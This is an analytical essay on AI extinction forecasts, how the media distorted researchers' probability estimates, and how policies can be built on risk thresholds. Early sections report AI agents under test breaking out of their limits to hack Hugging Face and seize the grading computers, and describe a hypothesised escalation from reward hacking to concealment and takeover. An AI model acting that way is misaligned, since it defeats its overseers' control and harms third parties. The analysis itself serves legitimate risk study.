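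Finally, the method is weakest for rare and extreme events. It probably underestimates risks in which a few enormous disasters cause most of the harm, it favours scenarios that resemble past ones, and it currently leaves out any route to success that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues think the bias towards familiar scenarios may be justified because they look only 12 months ahead. This is reasonable for crime, since next year's attacks will probably resemble this year's, but the routes left out could make up most of the risk of a takeover.

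### The incidents of 2026

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from cases in 2026 when AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation.

According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures, Christiano believes the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He thinks the cause is training, which produces AI systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

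If he is right, a dangerous AI wouldn't need a new motive. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account of how the same behaviour could grow, the surest way to get a high score on a hard enough task is to control the grading. People would object if they found out, so the AI might compromise the whole company to hide its control, then seek more power to protect what it had taken. Christiano told Patel that humanity could find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a far more capable system.

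The incident is less alarming as evidence of ambition because it happened during a hacking exercise. The agents were being tested on breaking into computers, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller step for them than it would be for an AI doing someone's accounts. After an investigation in August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored.

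Mowshowitz sees the claim that such an incident could snowball as a key point of disagreement, and doubts that many people believe it. He also lists milder outcomes. The AI might take its reward and lose interest in further control, it might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice in time to repair the damage.

How much the incident should change anyone's mind depends on which views they compare. Suppose a reader begins with three, and gives them these invented probabilities:

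| View of AI agents trained with today's methods | Before the incident | Chance of such an incident on this view | After the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay within the limits people set | 40% | 2% | 2.5% |
| They cheat for a high score but go no further | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| They would seize lasting control if they could | 10% | 60% | 19% |

The probability of the most worrying view nearly doubles, but almost all of the increase comes from the most comfortable view. The likelihood ratio between the most worrying view and the middle one is only 1.2. Someone who trusted AI agents to respect their limits should therefore be much more worried, while someone who already expected them to cheat has learned little about whether they would try to take over.

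The agents' behaviour after they had secured a high score would be better evidence. Stopping there would support the milder view, while extending their control or keeping people from taking it back would be one of the escalations that Christiano found missing. Researchers could check this by letting agents capture the grading system in a sealed test and then giving them more time, although a capable agent might realise it was being tested.

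Discovering dangerous behaviour early may be partly good news, as some of the concerned forecasters suggested in 2023. OpenAI did contain the agents, and nobody permanently lost control of anything. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

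## What numbers and dates do in public debate and policy

Human extinction became a subject of everyday news two months after the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave a deadline but no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger's deadline was the autumn of 2036, almost six years after Coxon's.

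### How reports changed Hubinger's estimate

Coxon used "decade" to mean the 2020s and Hubinger used it to mean the next ten years, but many reports merged the two claims. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarized the concerns of three Anthropic researchers, including Hubinger, as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The Irish Times credited a "whistleblower" with a forecast of more than 10% by 2030, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. L'Express kept Hubinger's ten-year period but attributed the 10% to Coxon. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, which reprinted a CNN report, reversed Hubinger's estimate, giving it as "under 10%".

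If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance within ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% within ten years. The Irish Times version therefore implies more than twice the risk that Hubinger described. He probably doesn't think the risk is constant, because he said in a follow-up post that current models pose "low" risk. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that he was worried about self-improving AI becoming superintelligent.

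Even people who heard the right number could interpret it differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Outsiders reasonably take the number literally, so a researcher who only means "I am very unsure" would be clearer giving a range.

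It is hard to say how much the number added to the alarm. Coxon's post, which contained no percentage, got more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the political response also came earlier. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow development.

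Hubinger's 10% didn't imply any particular policy, and Fortune complained that Coxon's warning didn't offer one either. In later interviews Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Someone could accept the 10% and still reject a ban, for example because they expected companies in other countries to ignore it.

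The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave Hubinger credit for specifying that he meant killing all humans, because people often use "existential risk" to mean very different things. But Lambert considers estimates of annihilation useless and thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He worries that the episode will push opinion to the extremes, and that people who want faster development may dismiss every safety concern as delusion, including the cyberattacks and biological threats he takes seriously. Harford was similarly concerned that attention to AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

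### What happened to the year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's group, takes its title from the year the group considered the single most likely for AGI. The title gives no probability for that year, and many readers took the date as a forecast. In the story's worse ending, the deaths do not come until 2030.

When the group published later dates at the turn of 2026, the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The new dates were medians for the arrival of the Automated Coder, and the group's models don't forecast extinction. In a correction in January 2026, the group wrote that several news articles contained substantial errors. It said its members had been highly uncertain from the start and had never confidently predicted a particular year. They still believed superintelligence might arrive soon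 and that people should prepare for it.

The correction was accurate, but the group's own titles have made the misunderstanding easy. It called its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast itself was less certain than the title and assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, described the update as moving the group's forecast "back to 2027", although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

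### Huang and Hinton on the 10%

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, objects to such numbers altogether. In a September interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, he called Geoffrey Hinton's warnings irresponsible. NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임* (2026) reports him saying that none of Hinton's predictions had come true and that the 10% figure had no basis in science. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as Geo News (2026) quotes him.

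Hinton replied on CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced, because nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. He had already admitted to the BBC that this applies to his own 10% figure. Both men agree that the figure isn't a measurement. Huang concludes that Hinton should stop repeating it, but Hinton argues that even a fairly small chance of an irreversible disaster deserves serious attention.

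Hinton's admission is a good reason not to treat 10% as more accurate than 5% or 20%, but it doesn't support an estimate of zero. In Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*, Huang himself puts the chance that 2030 will be the end of the world at 0%. That claim is more extreme than Hinton's and rests on no better method. It is about Coxon's deadline, not Hubinger's, though Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that Huang called the idea of humanity being gone in a decade "completely false".

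The Spanish technology site Xataka reported Hubinger's name, number and deadline correctly, then wrote that the figure meant nothing and could as easily be 90% or 0%. Taken literally, that would be frightening, because someone who found 90% and 0% equally plausible should act on a risk of 45%.

Huang's best evidence is Hinton's record. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, by 董, reports Huang's claim that AI has instead helped radiologists handle more cases, which has increased the demand for them. Hinton's advice combined a prediction about AI's capabilities with an assumption about how hospitals would use it, and the assumption failed badly. That is a reason to distrust his forecasts about jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people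 could control a superintelligence. Hinton has also made the opposite mistake of expecting AI to advance too slowly. He said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away.

Both sides also accuse each other of having a financial motive. Hinton pointed out that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the warnings might be marketing before Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. This accusation is harder to make against Coxon, who left two months before he would have received his equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Xataka observed that this shows he is sincere, but not that he is right.

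### The cost of a missed date

As the radiologists show, critics can use a missed date years later to attack a warning about something else. How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on what they originally claimed. Suppose a listener is undecided about a researcher who warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Either the researcher is well informed and 10% is correct, or the researcher is an alarmist and the real chance is 1%. If 2030 passes safely, the chance that the researcher was well informed falls only slightly, from 50% to about 48%:

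0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

Now suppose the listener thought the researcher had given a 90% chance. After a safe 2030, the same calculation gives about 9%:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09

When a newspaper reports a modest probability as a predicted date, it does lasting damage to the forecaster's reputation, because the date will most likely pass without the event and the forecaster will look foolish.

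A date can also distort plans if planners prepare only for the most likely year. If a forecaster gives 2028 a 20% chance of being the year a dangerous system arrives, and every other year a lower chance, an emergency team funded for 2028 alone would be ready in one case out of five. A smaller team that starts in 2027 and continues for as long as the danger does would be better. People make the same mistake if they stop saving for a pension because of a 10% risk, as The Irish Times joked, since they will probably live to need the money.

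### The cost of vague words

Leaving out numbers and dates avoids these problems but causes others, such as hiding disagreement about how likely an event is. Sherman Kent, a historian who became a senior CIA analyst, discovered this in 1951. His office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

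Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed fixed meanings for common expressions. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take five. Some of his colleagues disliked the idea, and years later the NATO officers whom Hickman cited still interpreted such expressions very differently.

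Christiano's "meaningful risk" of losing control has the same weakness as "serious possibility". A minister who hears it can't tell whether to spend more on reducing AI risk than on preparing for a pandemic, and nobody can judge afterwards whether he was right. Kent's scale would not help much, because it has too few terms for small probabilities. It describes both a 10% and a 3% chance of extinction as "almost certainly not". The superforecasters' 0.38% falls below the range for that phrase, and the only lower term is "impossible". When the possible loss is enormous, differences between small probabilities can matter, and numbers express them better than words.

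Even an accurate number may not be what a planner needs. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* (1996) about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought much about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. The company's future depended on that. A government could have a perfect estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe without knowing whether the danger came from terrorists or from the AI itself. Securing laboratories against terrorists would do little about the danger from the AI. Scenarios and mechanism arguments are more useful than such estimates for choosing between defences, because they describe how a disaster would happen.

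### When a different number changes the decision

Policymakers don't always need an exact probability. Often they only need to know whether the risk is above the level at which a measure becomes worth its cost. Let c be the cost of the measure as a share of everything at stake, r the fraction of the risk it removes, and p the probability of catastrophe without it. The measure is worth its cost if r × p is greater than c, so the break-even probability is:

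p = c ÷ r

Suppose a safety measure costs 0.1% of what is at stake and cuts the risk by a tenth. It breaks even at a risk of 1% (0.001 ÷ 0.1). These are the results for three of the estimates in this debate:

| Probability of extinction | Who gave it | Expected benefit, as a share of what is at stake | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster in 2022, by 2100 | 0.038% | 0.38 |
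| 3% | Median expert in 2022, by 2100 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10% | Hubinger's lower limit, within ten years | 1% | 10 |

The superforecasters would reject the measure, while the experts and Hubinger would both accept it. The decision therefore depends on whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, not on whether it is 3% or 10%. The deadlines also matter, because a measure that works for only ten years has to be justified by the risk in those ten years. If most of the experts' 3% falls after 2050, they might reject the measure too.

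A government that can't decide which estimate to believe can take a weighted average. A weight of 6.5% on Hubinger's 10% and 93.5% on the superforecasters' 0.38% gives an average just above 1%, which is still high enough to justify the measure. To reject it, the government has to be more than 93% confident that the lower figure is right. Few people have good enough evidence for that, given how badly the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

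Other measures have different break-even points. One that sacrifices 0.5% of what is at stake and cuts the risk by a tenth is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%, so it would be justified at 10% but not at 3%. A long halt to AI development could cause much larger losses, partly by delaying medical discoveries. If a measure increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions would, it is not justified at any value of p.

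People's values can matter as much as their probability estimates. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might think ten times as much is at stake. The same spending is then 0.01% of what is at stake, the break-even risk falls to 0.1%, and the measure is worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate. The calculation shows which beliefs the decision depends on, but it doesn't resolve the objection that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of such contested beliefs.

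### Acting on what AI systems can already do

Huang argues that companies that think they have lost control of their models should not release them until they regain it, according to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*. Applying this rule requires neither a probability nor a date. He also wants AI companies to change their priorities. He estimates that they put about 80% of their effort into making models more capable and 20% into evaluating safety, while Nvidia spends 80% of its research budget on checking its designs.

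Someone who puts p(doom) at 0% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept this rule. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack. 董 reports that Huang would also accept closing a laboratory whose technology was truly unsafe. That would cover such cases, but Huang leaves it to the companies to judge when they have lost control.

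In their safety policies, several AI companies name dangerous capabilities in advance, test their models for them, and commit to particular safeguards once a model has one of these capabilities or is close. Kokotajlo and a sceptic who expects the same capability in 2045 can support such a commitment while disagreeing about dates. If the capability never arrives, the company doesn't have to introduce the safeguards. Whoever writes the policy still has to judge the risk in advance, by deciding which capabilities are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

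The rule also works only if people can tell when a company has reached the threshold. That was hard with Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. In its August risk assessment, the company wrote that it was "seeing early signs of potential acceleration" and was less confident than before that the risk was low. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which could be below or above two. METR's November estimate of 1.9 was too close to two to show whether the threshold had been reached.

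The difficulty comes partly from uncertainty about the facts and partly from the policy's wording, which doesn't make it obvious how long a pace has to last to be "sustained". If the right baseline were 20% faster than the one METR used, the 1.9 would become about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2). "Progress" is also ambiguous, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic holds most of the evidence and decides how to apply its own policy, so outsiders can't easily resolve these questions.

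A company could reduce the ambiguity by stating beforehand who has the burden of proof. METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had reached the threshold by November if safeguards become mandatory as soon as the data can't rule out a factor of two, but not if they become mandatory only once the data rule out anything lower. No measurement can settle what p(doom) is, and people who disagree about it will disagree about which rule is better, since waiting for proof is more dangerous if the risk is high. But once they have chosen a rule, new measurements can settle whether the company has reached the threshold.

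Safeguards also take time to build. If stronger protection against theft takes a year to put in place, a company that begins when a test shows it has crossed the threshold will go without that protection for a year. It has to begin a year earlier, so it needs a forecast of when it will cross. Such forecasts can miss fast changes. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a certain amount by November. In November, the group concluded that AI had reached that amount. A company that had waited for the forecast to show a high chance would have started too late.
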